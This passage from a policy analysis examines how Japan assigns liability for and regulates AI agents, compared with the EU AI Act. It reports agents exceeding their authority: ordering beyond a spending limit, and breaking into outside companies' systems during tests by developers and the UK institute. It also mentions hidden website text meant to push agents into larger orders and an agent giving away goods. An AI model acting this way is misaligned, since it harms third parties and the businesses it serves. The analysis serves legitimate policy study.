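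The group proposed judging businesses that use substitute AI by the approach the Supreme Court took to banks in its decisions on cash machines, where no clerk checks each withdrawal. The court asked whether the bank had set up and managed the whole system to keep thieves out as far as possible. It did not treat a payment to a thief as proof of carelessness in itself.

To get this lighter treatment, a business needs a good reason to do without a person, such as a volume of work that staff couldn't handle. The AI, together with any human checks around it, must also do the job at least as well as an ordinary person. METI's summary describes an X-ray inspection system that finds about 98 percent of foreign objects under set conditions but misses the tip of a knife blade in a bag, and the tip injures a customer. If the inspection company had trained reviewers and checked that the AI's accuracy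 wasn't slipping, it might not be negligent. The customer might then have to claim against the bag's manufacturer.

The required standard can also rise without a change in legislation. The group compared AI with ordinary workers for now, but expected that courts might compare it with other reliable systems once those become common. An agent that met the standard in 2026 might then fall short of it in 2028.

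A weakness of the approach is that a provider can reduce its liability by calling its agent assistive and warning customers to check everything. A retailer who bought the agent to save time probably won't check everything, and may have to pay when something goes wrong. The study group still held that a warning may not be enough if an agent tends to behave in ways that users can't foresee or control, and that the provider may then have to build in safeguards. But a warning costs much less than a safer agent, and the retailer would have to prove that the warning wasn't enough.

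One contributor to the group's discussions said that people pay less attention when they work with a highly capable AI, so it may sometimes be unfair to blame a professional for missing its mistake. The group recorded the point as worth further study.

### A customer-service agent

The group covered agents only in a supplement. It thought it was too early to say in detail who should be liable for them, because experts worldwide were still working out how to assess and manage their risks.

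Its example is a company that sells online courses and uses an agent to answer customers. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a course. The agent searches several sources and wrongly says it does. The customer enrols and then has to pay the full price.

The agent could count as substitute AI, since it shortens waiting times and answers at night, when staff can't. But the company would need to show that its service as a whole was as accurate as a competent employee, for instance because the agent passed difficult questions to staff. The group suggested the company should also learn from wrong answers and tell customers they were dealing with AI. If the agent wasn't accurate enough to work alone, the company should have had staff check its answers. Either way, the group expected courts to demand a high standard of care when a consumer's important interests are at stake.

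The group left more precise duties to be defined in future versions of the AI Guidelines for Business, so delays in revising the guidelines also slow the development of the law on compensation.

### An order for 300,000 yen

Suppose the retailer tells its purchasing agent to spend up to 100,000 yen on ice cream. The agent orders 300,000 yen's worth, and the wholesaler accepts at once.

If a human buyer had done this, the Civil Code would determine who is liable. Under Article 99, a contract that a representative makes within their authority binds the person they represent. Under Article 110, a contract that exceeds that authority can also bind that person if the other side had good reason to believe the representative had the authority to make it. Otherwise the retailer could refuse the order, and the wholesaler could usually claim against the buyer personally.

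Japanese law has not settled who is liable when software places an order. An AI agent can't hold legal rights or duties, so the wholesaler can't sue it, and it is unclear whether the rules on representatives apply to it. A court might treat the agent as a tool, like a fax machine, which would make the order the retailer's own. The retailer could then try to cancel the order as a mistake, but would generally fail if the retailer itself had been grossly careless.

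Under either approach, liability would probably depend a lot on how the order looked to the wholesaler. If the shop usually spends 80,000 yen and the weather is cold, an order for 300,000 yen should have prompted a phone call. If the shop spent 280,000 yen in the same week last year, the wholesaler had little reason to call. And if the wholesaler had hidden text on its website to make agents order more, it could hardly claim to have trusted the order.

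If the purchase contract stands, the retailer pays 300,000 yen, keeps the 100,000 yen's worth that it wanted, and sells the rest for 120,000 yen, losing 80,000 yen. Whether the provider must cover this loss depends on the retailer's contract with the provider. Someone in METI's study group pointed out that contracts for services such as route planning usually make the provider pay only for deliberate harm or gross negligence. Under such a clause, the retailer would get nothing for an ordinary mistake. If the contract instead capped compensation at three months' fees, and the fee was 10,000 yen a month, the retailer would get 30,000 yen and bear the other 50,000. The provider might then try to recover its 30,000 yen from the model's developer under a separate contract.

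Suppose a court finds there was no contract. The wholesaler takes the ice cream back but loses 60,000 yen on delivery and spoilage. To recover that money, it would have to prove that the retailer, the provider or the developer was negligent. A shop that places one order a week could easily have someone approve it, so it would struggle to show it needed to let the agent act alone. A chain that reorders thousands of items overnight would have a better case, provided it had tested the agent and limited its spending. If the retailer and the provider were both negligent and together caused the loss, the wholesaler could claim the full 60,000 yen from either.

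Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Amount | What the claimant has to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler against retailer, for the price | 300,000 yen | The order came from the retailer's agent, and there was good reason to trust it | The order, earlier orders, messages between the two |
| Retailer against provider, for the surplus | 80,000 yen | The retailer set a limit, and the provider broke its promise that the agent would respect it | The instruction, the contract, the provider's logs |
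| Provider against developer | 30,000 yen | The model caused the error, rather than the provider's settings | The developer's tests and records of updates |
| Wholesaler against any of the three, if there is no contract | 60,000 yen | Carelessness, and a link between it and the loss | Mostly internal documents of the company it sues |

### What a court can do about missing evidence

A record of the order may not settle who is liable. In Japan Today's *An AI agent spent your money*, a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show where the order came from, but that doesn't prove the shopper authorised it.

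The person who claims compensation normally has to prove the case, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, although this doesn't help if the company never kept logs. If the company objects that the documents contain trade secrets, the court weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. If the company disobeys an order, the court can accept the claimant's account of the documents' contents.

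Courts sometimes help claimants by presuming negligence. In 1996, the Supreme Court presumed negligence when a doctor causes an accident by departing from a drug's printed instructions without good reason. METI's study group thought that courts might make similar presumptions about AI, but only in exceptional cases. A plausible example would be a business that switched off an approval step the developer had told it to keep on.

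It can also be hard to prove what caused the harm. The group imagined an inspection company that used an AI with 70 percent accuracy when it should have used one with 90 percent. The weaker AI misses 30 of every 100 faulty items, and the better one would have missed 10. The better AI would therefore have caught at least 20 of those 30 items, but nobody can tell whether it would have caught the one that injured a particular customer. The probability that it would have is at least two in three, while a Japanese court normally requires a "high degree of probability".

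In lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some courts avoided this problem by awarding damages in proportion to the probability that a claimant had the disease. For a loss of 900,000 yen and a probability of two in three, the award would be 600,000 yen. The study group expected this method to be useful for AI only in rare cases.

### The panel of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a government panel of 12 experts began discussing AI agents, including questions of contracts, compensation and work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Its chair is Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo and a member of METI's study group. The panel aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister for digital transformation, said he wanted to avoid a "vacuum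 of responsibility".

Officials gave the panel an example much like the ice cream order, in which a shopper tells an agent to buy earphones for up to 20,000 yen and it orders a pair for 50,000. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the officials listed possible duties for the developer, the provider and the shopper, but didn't say who should pay. The panel will also consider agents that deal with other agents, records for checking what an agent did, insurance, accident investigations, and whether product liability could apply.

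Emiko Maruyama, a Keio University professor who also sits on the panel, had said in October that if a person has to confirm each contract or payment, the decision is clearly human and existing law can handle it. She added that this wouldn't suit transactions that need to happen quickly, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The retailer could confirm its weekly order in a few seconds, but the chain that reorders thousands of items a night would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

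Officials told the panel that the government should discuss these questions without waiting for specific services to appear. This approach is more forward-looking than responding after harm usually is. But businesses were already buying agents in 2025, and the panel's conclusions are at least half a year away. The government would then need more time to publish guidance or change a law.

The panel's work on licensed professions is moving faster, and the government plans to set out its basic approach by the end of 2026. A tax accountant who uses AI to draft a return is unlikely to break the law, but a company that sells the public an AI tax accountant might. The justice ministry made a similar distinction for legal services in August 2026. It generally allows AI that helps businesses draft and check documents, provided the service isn't designed for disputes, but AI that writes court filings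 may be illegal. Licensing also gives people who suffer a loss a qualified person to hold responsible, whereas if an unlicensed agent does the work, they have to find someone else to claim against.

### Removing rules that stand in AI's way

The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to find those that make AI harder to use (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*). Its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is discussing rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finalise its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Akinai reported that the government also asked companies to name, by 30 October 2026, rules that get in their way.

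Some of these rules probably waste time. Officials described a city that used satellite images and AI to check which crops farmers had planted, which took about 40 people instead of 300 and 320 hours instead of 2,100. Other rules protect people, such as the requirement that two doctors read the images from public health screening. The government is considering whether one doctor would be enough, partly by testing how AI could help.

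Officials showed the panel a draft principle that would make using AI the default once someone has confirmed that it is at least as accurate and safe as people. This is close to METI's test for substitute AI. But when the government removes a rule that requires a human check, it removes a safeguard against harm and leaves people more reliant on compensation afterward. It would be safer to settle who pays for the AI's errors before removing such a rule. Under the present timetable, the recommendations on removing rules are due about a month before the panel's report on liability.

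### Can liability replace regulation?

Liability has advantages for a technology that changes every few months. Nobody has to predict how agents will fail, and a provider can choose the cheapest way to prevent losses, whether that is a spending limit, better tests or an approval step. The duty of care also applies to a company that does not know about the AI Guidelines for Business. Because a judge can ask what was reasonable at the time, the standard can change with the technology between revisions of the guidelines.

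But companies can respond to a standard only if they know roughly what it is. Judges set it one dispute at a time, and Japan has few judgments on AI. If a case takes two years and the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every eight months, the judgment will concern an agent that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current agents can. The court's reasoning may still be useful, but the details will probably be out of date. METI's guidance gives companies some idea of the standard, though they can't be sure that a court will follow it.

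Small losses are a more common problem. Few retailers would sue over 80,000 yen, especially if they needed an expert to explain the provider's software. Suppose the same fault costs a thousand retailers 80,000 yen each, or 80 million yen in total, and the provider could have prevented it for 20 million. If only one retailer in ten recovers its loss, the provider pays 8 million yen, which is 12 million less than prevention would have cost. Easier group claims or automatic refunds would make the provider cover more of the losses and give it more reason to prevent such faults.

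Some victims never learn of their loss. Akira Tokutsu, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, warned a consumer panel that the interests of a shopping agent's provider or sponsors may differ from the user's (Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *「AI対AI」時代の消費者保護 AI事業者と利用者の利益相反を指摘 消費者委の専門調査会で得津教授* (2026)). An agent might recommend a sponsor's earphones when a cheaper pair was just as good, and the shopper would see no reason to complain. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that in late November the panel's secretariat proposed preventive measures that don't depend on people noticing harm.

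Very large losses also weaken the incentive to be careful. A provider with assets of 50 million yen can't pay for 5 billion yen of damage, so liability beyond the first 50 million gives it no further financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance would help victims, and an insurer might refuse to cover an agent with poor safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is little data yet on losses caused by agents. Harm on this scale strengthens the case for duties that apply before release, like those a government working group proposed in November 2026 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun).

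Settlements can stop others from learning from a failure. A participant in METI's study group warned that companies may prefer to pay a victim rather than disclose evidence in court, and so withhold information that could make AI safer. The participant suggested that the state might need its own ways to collect this information. A secret settlement compensates one retailer without alerting others or the officials who revise the guidelines.

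Many agents also run on models from foreign developers. A Japanese court can usually hear a claim against a foreign developer if the harm occurred in Japan and the developer could have foreseen that, or if the developer does business there. Offering a service in Japanese is good evidence of doing business in Japan. Japanese law will usually apply as well. However, a contract may require arbitration, and if the developer has no assets in Japan, a claimant who wins in Tokyo may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. In practice, most business users will claim against their Japanese provider. This gives the provider a reason to choose its developer carefully, but it can do so only if the developer shares its test results.

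None of this helps an outsider when a foreign developer's agent enters its systems during a test. There is no Japanese provider to sue. The two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have claimed compensation if the company had not told them.

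## What the state can do after harm, and the plan for binding duties

A company can't sue over an intrusion it never noticed, but the government could still investigate it. Under the AI Promotion Act, officials can ask a developer what happened and advise it to change its practices, but they can't compel it to answer or fine it for ignoring the advice. In November 2026, a government working group proposed giving the state both powers over providers of the most capable AI.

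### The working parts of the AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, says the Act was needed because Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI and many people were worried about the risks. Much of the Act is therefore about promoting AI. It created a headquarters in which the prime minister and all other ministers set AI policy. According to One Asia Lawyers, only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles effectively applies to companies.

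Four provisions matter most when AI causes harm:

- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with the measures of national and local government.
- Article 13 provides for government guidelines on the proper development and use of AI.
- Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases in which improper or inappropriate development or use of AI infringed people's rights, and then gives guidance and advice.
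- A supplementary clause tells the government to review how the Act is working as conditions change, and to take any measures it finds necessary.

These provisions form a small agile cycle in which the government sets goals through guidelines, finds out what goes wrong, and revises the law. But it can't find out much without information from companies, and Article 7 sets no penalty for refusing to provide it.

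Getting that information was one of the main reasons for having a statute. In December 2024, the expert panel behind the Act argued that the government needed a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, Jiji Press reported. The panel also wanted to limit legal regulation to matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily.

The government issued its Article 13 guideline in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline has separate advice for developers and businesses, for public bodies, and for individuals. Under the guideline, companies should manage AI risks from development through to use, be open with the people affected, and make their systems safe enough. This advice doesn't explain how a retailer, for example, should limit an agent's access to its payroll.

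The public had a week in November 2025 to comment on the draft. The Cabinet Office's summary of the 352 comments includes calls for rules with penalties and for compulsory labels on AI-generated material. One objection was that the government should consider legislation before leaving matters to people's own initiative. Some commenters were therefore asking for binding rules well before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

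### Laws that already bind

Japan's older laws apply whether or not someone uses AI. A fraudster who writes messages with a chatbot is still committing fraud. The Attorneys Act restricts who may sell certain legal services, and the Employment Security Act requires licences for some recruitment businesses. When the government asked in early 2026 which rules were holding AI back, it received 610 submissions, and its response covers how both laws apply to AI services. Companies would have little reason to ask about these laws if they felt free to ignore them.

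The 2024 panel wanted to keep relying on industry-specific laws for essential services, according to a summary of its report. This makes sense because a transport regulator knows more about trains than an AI regulator would. But these laws mostly apply when a business uses AI, and a member of the 2026 working group observed that they don't cover the development and testing of models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems during tests, so these laws would have offered little protection.

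### The Article 16 record

The government began its first Article 16 studies before the AI headquarters was in place. They covered AI that makes sexual deepfakes (fake images or videos of real people) and AI used in hiring and staff evaluation. The Cabinet Office published the results in September 2025. Officials found that advances in AI had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that support groups were recording more victims. Companies could already buy AI to help with interviews, pay reviews and staff placement, but few used it.

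After the two studies, officials planned to keep watching deepfakes and consider measures against them, and to consider measures on hiring if necessary. The Cabinet Office also planned further studies of how companies use AI, how developers make it safer, and which cases infringe people's rights. Such studies can shorten the notice delay, but they don't protect anyone until the government acts on the findings.

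Two better-known cases concerned particular companies. It isn't clear whether the government formally used Article 16 in either, but both cases show how it deals with a large foreign company.

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users were soon making videos with characters from Japanese anime. Six days later, on 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported that, according to the digital minister, the government had asked for an "opt-in" system, in which OpenAI would need permission before using someone's characters. The government also wanted a way to pay rights holders, and deletion of their material on request.

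Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* reports that OpenAI planned an opt-out system, more openness about training data and stronger filters. An opt-out system requires rights holders to find out about the problem and object. The government got a quick response, but apparently not the main change it had asked for.

Akihisa Shiozaki, then a member of parliament without a post in the Cabinet Office, went further. He wrote that if nothing improved, the government should consider using Article 16 to ask how Sora 2 and its filters worked and how OpenAI had handled deletion requests (Comics Beat). There is no public sign that the government did so. A year later, as a state minister, Shiozaki opened the working group that would review the Act.

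In January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 16 January, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and had received no response. She promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing changed (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). Officials had also sent X written questions about safeguards (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026).

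Bernama (2026) reported that the government asked X for its plan to deal with the images and said that guidance under the AI Promotion Act might follow. At that point, the government had not yet used even formal guidance, which is a mild step. X's eventual response to the Cabinet Office does not appear to be public.

X did change Grok, but Japan probably had little to do with it. xAI had announced limits on editing images of real people two days before Onoda spoke, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). By then the British regulator, Ofcom (2026), had opened a formal investigation under the UK's Online Safety Act, a binding law. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept investigating to find out what had gone wrong. Agile governance also needs such findings, because a government can't use a failure to improve its rules unless it knows the cause.

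Britain and the EU had binding rules for online platforms when the images spread, but those rules didn't prevent them either. The EU opened its formal investigation only on 26 January (Chan, 2026, *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*), ten days after Japan had spoken out. Japan's weakness was what it could do next if X didn't answer. Its own study had warned about sexual deepfakes four months before, so the government had noticed the risk in time to act.

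The most damaging evidence comes from the working group that reviewed the Act, which found that some companies had not cooperated with Article 16 inquiries, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The group did not name the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders can't tell whether X was among them, how many refused, or whether they had a good reason. A company might hesitate to send trade secrets to a ministry without clear legal protection. Still, the panel behind the Act had wanted a statute partly to obtain such cooperation.

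Article 16 would also be hard to apply to agents that break into other companies' systems. A member of the working group noted that it presupposes an infringement of someone's rights, and wondered whether the government should be able to require reports when there is only a risk of infringement. For example, a developer might catch its agent scanning a hospital's network and stop it before it gets in. Learning about this near miss could help other hospitals prepare, but it isn't clear that the government could even analyse it under Article 16 as a case of harm.

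### Thirty days from first meeting to bill outline

The review's substantive work began on 28 October 2026. The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Its chair is Joji Shishido, who also leads the government's panel on liability for agents. The group has no consumer representative, although MIC's panel on the voluntary guidelines has one.

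Shiozaki told the first meeting that arguing about whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, one view among members was that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that the law might now need to require some disclosure. Members also raised the idea of emergency orders where public safety was at stake, and asked what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

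Others worried that an AI law would overreach by covering problems that privacy law or industry rules could handle. A company that can't tell whether a law applies to it may avoid useful projects to be safe. If Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad, Japanese companies would bear the cost of complying while foreign competitors ignored the rules.

By the second meeting, on 11 November, officials had drawn up a proposal that addressed much of this. They divided AI by capability and risk, and saw a strong need for new binding law in only one of the four resulting categories:

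| | Specified severe risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a capability threshold | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The severe risks include cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They also include serious disruption from AI systems, such as agents, that behave in unexpected ways.

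Officials circulated the outline of the group's report among its members, who agreed on it on 18 November without meeting. On 27 November, 30 days after the first meeting, the government had an outline of a bill. It wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but Jiji Press gave no date.

This is much faster than revising the voluntary guidelines, which takes about six months once work begins. The comparison makes the bill look faster than it is, because an outline leaves out much of what companies need to know, while each new version of the guidelines is ready to use. But it shows that officials can work quickly on binding rules when ministers want them to.

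"The group agreed" might overstate what a seven-person group can settle in three weeks, and the hard questions are mostly still open.

### How the draft would work

Suppose a foreign company offers a very capable AI agent that many people in Japan use, and the agent gets into a Japanese hospital's computers while carrying out an unrelated task.

The company would already have had a duty to take safety measures. According to a Kyodo News report reposted by Sina, these include making AI refuse to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and preventing it from unexpectedly entering other companies' servers. The company would also have to report serious harm to the government, which could demand further information.

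If officials found the safety measures inadequate, they would recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, officials could order it to act. The company would face a penalty if it disobeyed the order, and could also face one for failing to report. The people and businesses that use the AI would not face these penalties.

The working group calls such penalties "indirect" because a company would not be punished simply for having had poor safeguards. It is as if drivers could be fined for speeding only after refusing a police officer's order to slow down. A developer that neglected safety until the hospital incident, then reported it promptly and did everything officials asked, would face no penalty under this law.

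There is a reasonable case for this design. Nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards are adequate for the most capable agents, and it would be harsh to punish a company for failing to meet a standard that officials couldn't describe. An order can specify exactly what the company must fix. Officials can also revise orders from month to month while the general duty in the statute stays the same, which is similar to what METI's study group wanted when it said laws should set goals.

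Indirect penalties do little to prevent the first intrusion. Suppose officials take a week to investigate, then give the company two weeks to respond to a recommendation and two more to obey an order. The earliest penalty for poor safeguards would come five weeks after the incident, while an agent can break into a network within hours. A company that waits for the order and then obeys it also risks no fine. It might still lose customers, owe compensation or break another country's law, so the draft relies heavily on those pressures to prevent harm.

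The duty to report may matter more than the penalties for poor safeguards, because some victims of the 2026 intrusions noticed nothing. With a reporting duty, officials could warn other possible victims as soon as the developer knew. But a developer can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about, so the reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep reliable logs.

### A larger role for Japan AISI

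The outline of 18 November added an expanded role for Japan AISI. The idea predates the summer's intrusions. A Cabinet Office paper from April 2026 lists three meetings in February and March at which another government working group discussed strengthening the institute.

At present, a developer that refused to let Japan AISI test a model would face no penalty. The outline does not settle whether that will change or how far the institute's new role will go. The institute might only advise officials, who would otherwise have to judge a developer's safety measures from the developer's own description. Or it might test models itself, before or after release, and its results could help determine which companies the law covers.

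The second would be much more useful for agents because their abilities can change faster than paperwork. It would also need skilled staff, computing power and access to models that companies regard as valuable secrets. The UK AI Security Institute had all of these in July 2026 and still let agents it was testing act against real people and organisations. Giving Japan AISI more to test without better containment could add to the risk it is meant to reduce.

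### What is still undecided

The capability threshold is the biggest gap. The EU and California base theirs on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to count. But a working group member expected the computing power needed for a given ability to fall, and thought the law would need to measure abilities as well. Otherwise, a developer could build a dangerous model with too little computing power to reach the limit. Measuring abilities is also difficult, because the result depends on how good the test is and which tools the agent may use.

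The government hasn't settled several other matters:

- how many users a service needs in Japan before the law applies;
- what kind of penalties companies would face, and how large they would be;
- which duties apply during research and development, and which only once a company offers a service;
- how to make foreign companies comply.

Whether the duties cover development matters a great deal for agents, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests, some of them with models that the public couldn't use. The outline targets companies that provide AI services, including foreign ones if people in Japan use their services to some extent. A developer with millions of Japanese customers might have to contain its agents during tests as well, or the duty might cover only the products it sells. A developer with no customers in Japan would probably not be covered at all, even if its agent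 broke into a Japanese hospital.

Enforcement abroad is hard for any country. Kyodo News reported on 11 November that the rules were meant to let the government act against companies that refuse to talk to it. A company with a Tokyo office and large Japanese revenues has something to lose by refusing, but one that only offers a model for download on a foreign website may not.

The full reform plan is due by the end of 2026. The original Act took about eight months from the expert panel's report to full effect. At that pace, the amendments would be in force around September 2027, though a law with penalties may well take longer. If UK AISI's estimates hold, by then the hacking tasks that agents can complete will be roughly two to four times as long as they were when officials outlined the bill.

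### What the companies wanted

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the telecoms company NTT, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions and the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI. OpenAI and Sakana AI kept their papers private. OpenAI's choice is regrettable because its agents had caused the best-known incident of the year.

Anthropic went furthest in support of regulation. It called AI developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and backed clear rules, with government oversight, for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and Japan to recognize reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process.

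Such rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a company that has never written a risk report, so its support isn't disinterested. But that support also weakens the claim that binding duties for leading developers would be unworkable, because Anthropic asked for duties it would have to carry out itself.

Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It argued that any incident reporting should fit existing rules on reporting cyberattacks and cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. This limit would spare officials many trivial reports. But they would also not be told about near misses, on which METI's study group had rightly proposed collecting data, or about an intrusion in Korea by an agent equally available in Japan.

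Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not its models were open-weight. SB Intuitions argued that if the rules didn't reach services from foreign companies and servers, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the burden. It also wanted the government to ask only for necessary information and to protect trade secrets.

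The outline of 18 November includes several of these requests. It covers foreign services, promises care with trade secrets, and sets the goals of consistency with other countries' rules and no duplicate paperwork. These provisions are sensible, and members had raised some of the same points before the hearing, so their inclusion isn't good evidence of regulatory capture. The choice of witnesses is more worrying, because the group heard from six AI and telecoms companies but apparently not from a hospital, a small business or anyone whose systems an agent had entered.

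### What stays with soft law

Most uses of agents would remain under the voluntary guidelines. The working group thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, or to cover all of AI's risks in one law. It also wanted to consider excluding services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

The retailer whose agent orders too much ice cream would therefore have no new duties. The provider that turned another company's model into the ordering service would probably have none either. The working group thought the company supplying the underlying AI should take the safety measures, and urged caution about giving the same duties to businesses that only build on it.

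This makes sense for the model itself, since a retailer can't retrain it to stop attacking other computers. But a provider can make a safe model dangerous by connecting it to a company's bank account and removing the approval step, and the developer may never know about either decision.

The same division could weaken incident reporting. Suppose the retailer's agent gets into the wholesaler's systems to look for lower prices. The wholesaler complains to the retailer, and the retailer calls the provider. Neither the retailer nor the provider has to tell the government, and the developer, which might have to, doesn't hear about it. The government could close this gap without putting small companies through full safety reviews, for instance by requiring providers to report serious incidents to the developer and Japan AISI.

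Open-weight models make the division even harder. If a small company downloads one, strips out its safeguards and sells it as an agent, the original developer has no control over the result. Treating the seller as a business that merely builds on someone else's safe product would make little sense.

### Did soft law fail?

The plan for penalties looks like an admission that voluntary rules don't work. The government asked companies for information, and some refused. X had not answered the government's request when the minister spoke about Grok. Anthropic could have defended self-regulation but called it insufficient. The working group concluded that the state needed penalties to back up its requests for information.

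Yet the group wants to keep the AI Guidelines for Business for most AI, and did not conclude that they had failed. It presented no evidence on whether companies that followed them had fewer accidents. It documented a narrower failure, in which officials needed facts that only companies had and the law gave companies no strong reason to provide them.

Supporters of agile governance could reply that the review shows the system is working. The Act included a review clause, and the 2024 panel had recommended continuing to examine the system as risks changed. METI's study group had always accepted that grave risks might need detailed regulation. In June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council argued that updating rules could mean introducing or strengthening them as well as relaxing them. By that standard, a bill outline less than 15 months after the Act took full effect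 is a success.

Almost any outcome would fit this reply, because the review clause has no deadline and no criterion for deciding when voluntary cooperation has failed. If the government had kept the Act unchanged, it could have said that it had reviewed the law and found it adequate. A fairer test is whether the government's own monitoring prompted the change, and whether the change came before serious harm.

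The record on that test is mixed. The government's own inquiries revealed the refusals, as should happen in a working cycle. But officials knew about sexual deepfakes months before the Grok affair and did not prevent it, and members of the public had asked for penalties in 2025. The push for binding duties on agents grew stronger only after the intrusions of 2026, most of which the companies themselves had disclosed. If they hadn't, the review might have come much later.

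Agile governance needs steady information about what AI is doing, and one of its central assumptions was that companies would provide it voluntarily. The review clause let Japan change direction quickly, but only after some companies had proved this assumption wrong. A binding duty to report serious incidents would help the voluntary guidelines too, because the panels that revise them could learn from failures that companies now keep to themselves.

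## How binding law handles agents: the EU AI Act

The European Union can already demand answers from AI developers and penalise those that refuse, a power Japan's government wants. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of the general-purpose models that most agents run on. The EU AI Act also imposes duties on companies before they release AI, which Japan has mostly avoided doing. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

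### Two routes to an agent

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build on them, so an agent can come under both.

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The most advanced models may carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, so their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

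The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* This partly addresses the worry in Japan's working group that developers will soon need less computing power to build a dangerous model.

The rules for complete systems depend on what the system is for:

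- The Act bans some uses, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause serious harm.
- High-risk uses carry the heaviest duties. They include safety components of products such as machinery, and listed uses in eight areas, among them hiring, education and policing.
- Chatbots have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes need a label.
- Other uses carry almost no duties.

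An agent that orders ice cream for a shop falls into the last group, since none of the eight areas covers buying stock. A retailer in France using such an agent therefore has about as few duties under the Act as a retailer in Japan has under Japanese law. But the developer of a very capable model has binding duties in the EU and, so far, none in Japan.

### Where agents appear in the rules

The Commission proposed the Act before companies sold today's kind of agents, and the Act has no separate category for them. The Commission considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover agents, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

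Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems, including agents that coordinate with one another, count as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring tool into five agents that each look harmless. The draft applies only where the linked agents are meant to serve a high-risk purpose together, so *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of agents, goes too far when it suggests that treating linked systems as one could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

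The July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models goes into more detail. Developers that sign it agree to test how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps. They must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code also covers collusion between AI systems. The largest developers therefore had European guidance on agents eight months before MIC and METI published their first definition of an agent, but the code is of little use to a company that only buys one.

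Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act still fits agents badly. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear limits when a company releases it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is easy to identify. One of the paper's examples is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a games console.

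Providers of high-risk systems must declare how accurate their systems are and make them robust. It is hard to think of an accuracy score that would have predicted the free console. Gardhouse et al. accept that robustness comes closer to what matters for agents, though it is hard to achieve. Providers can at least test whether customers can talk an agent into a discount.

### An agent that screens job applicants

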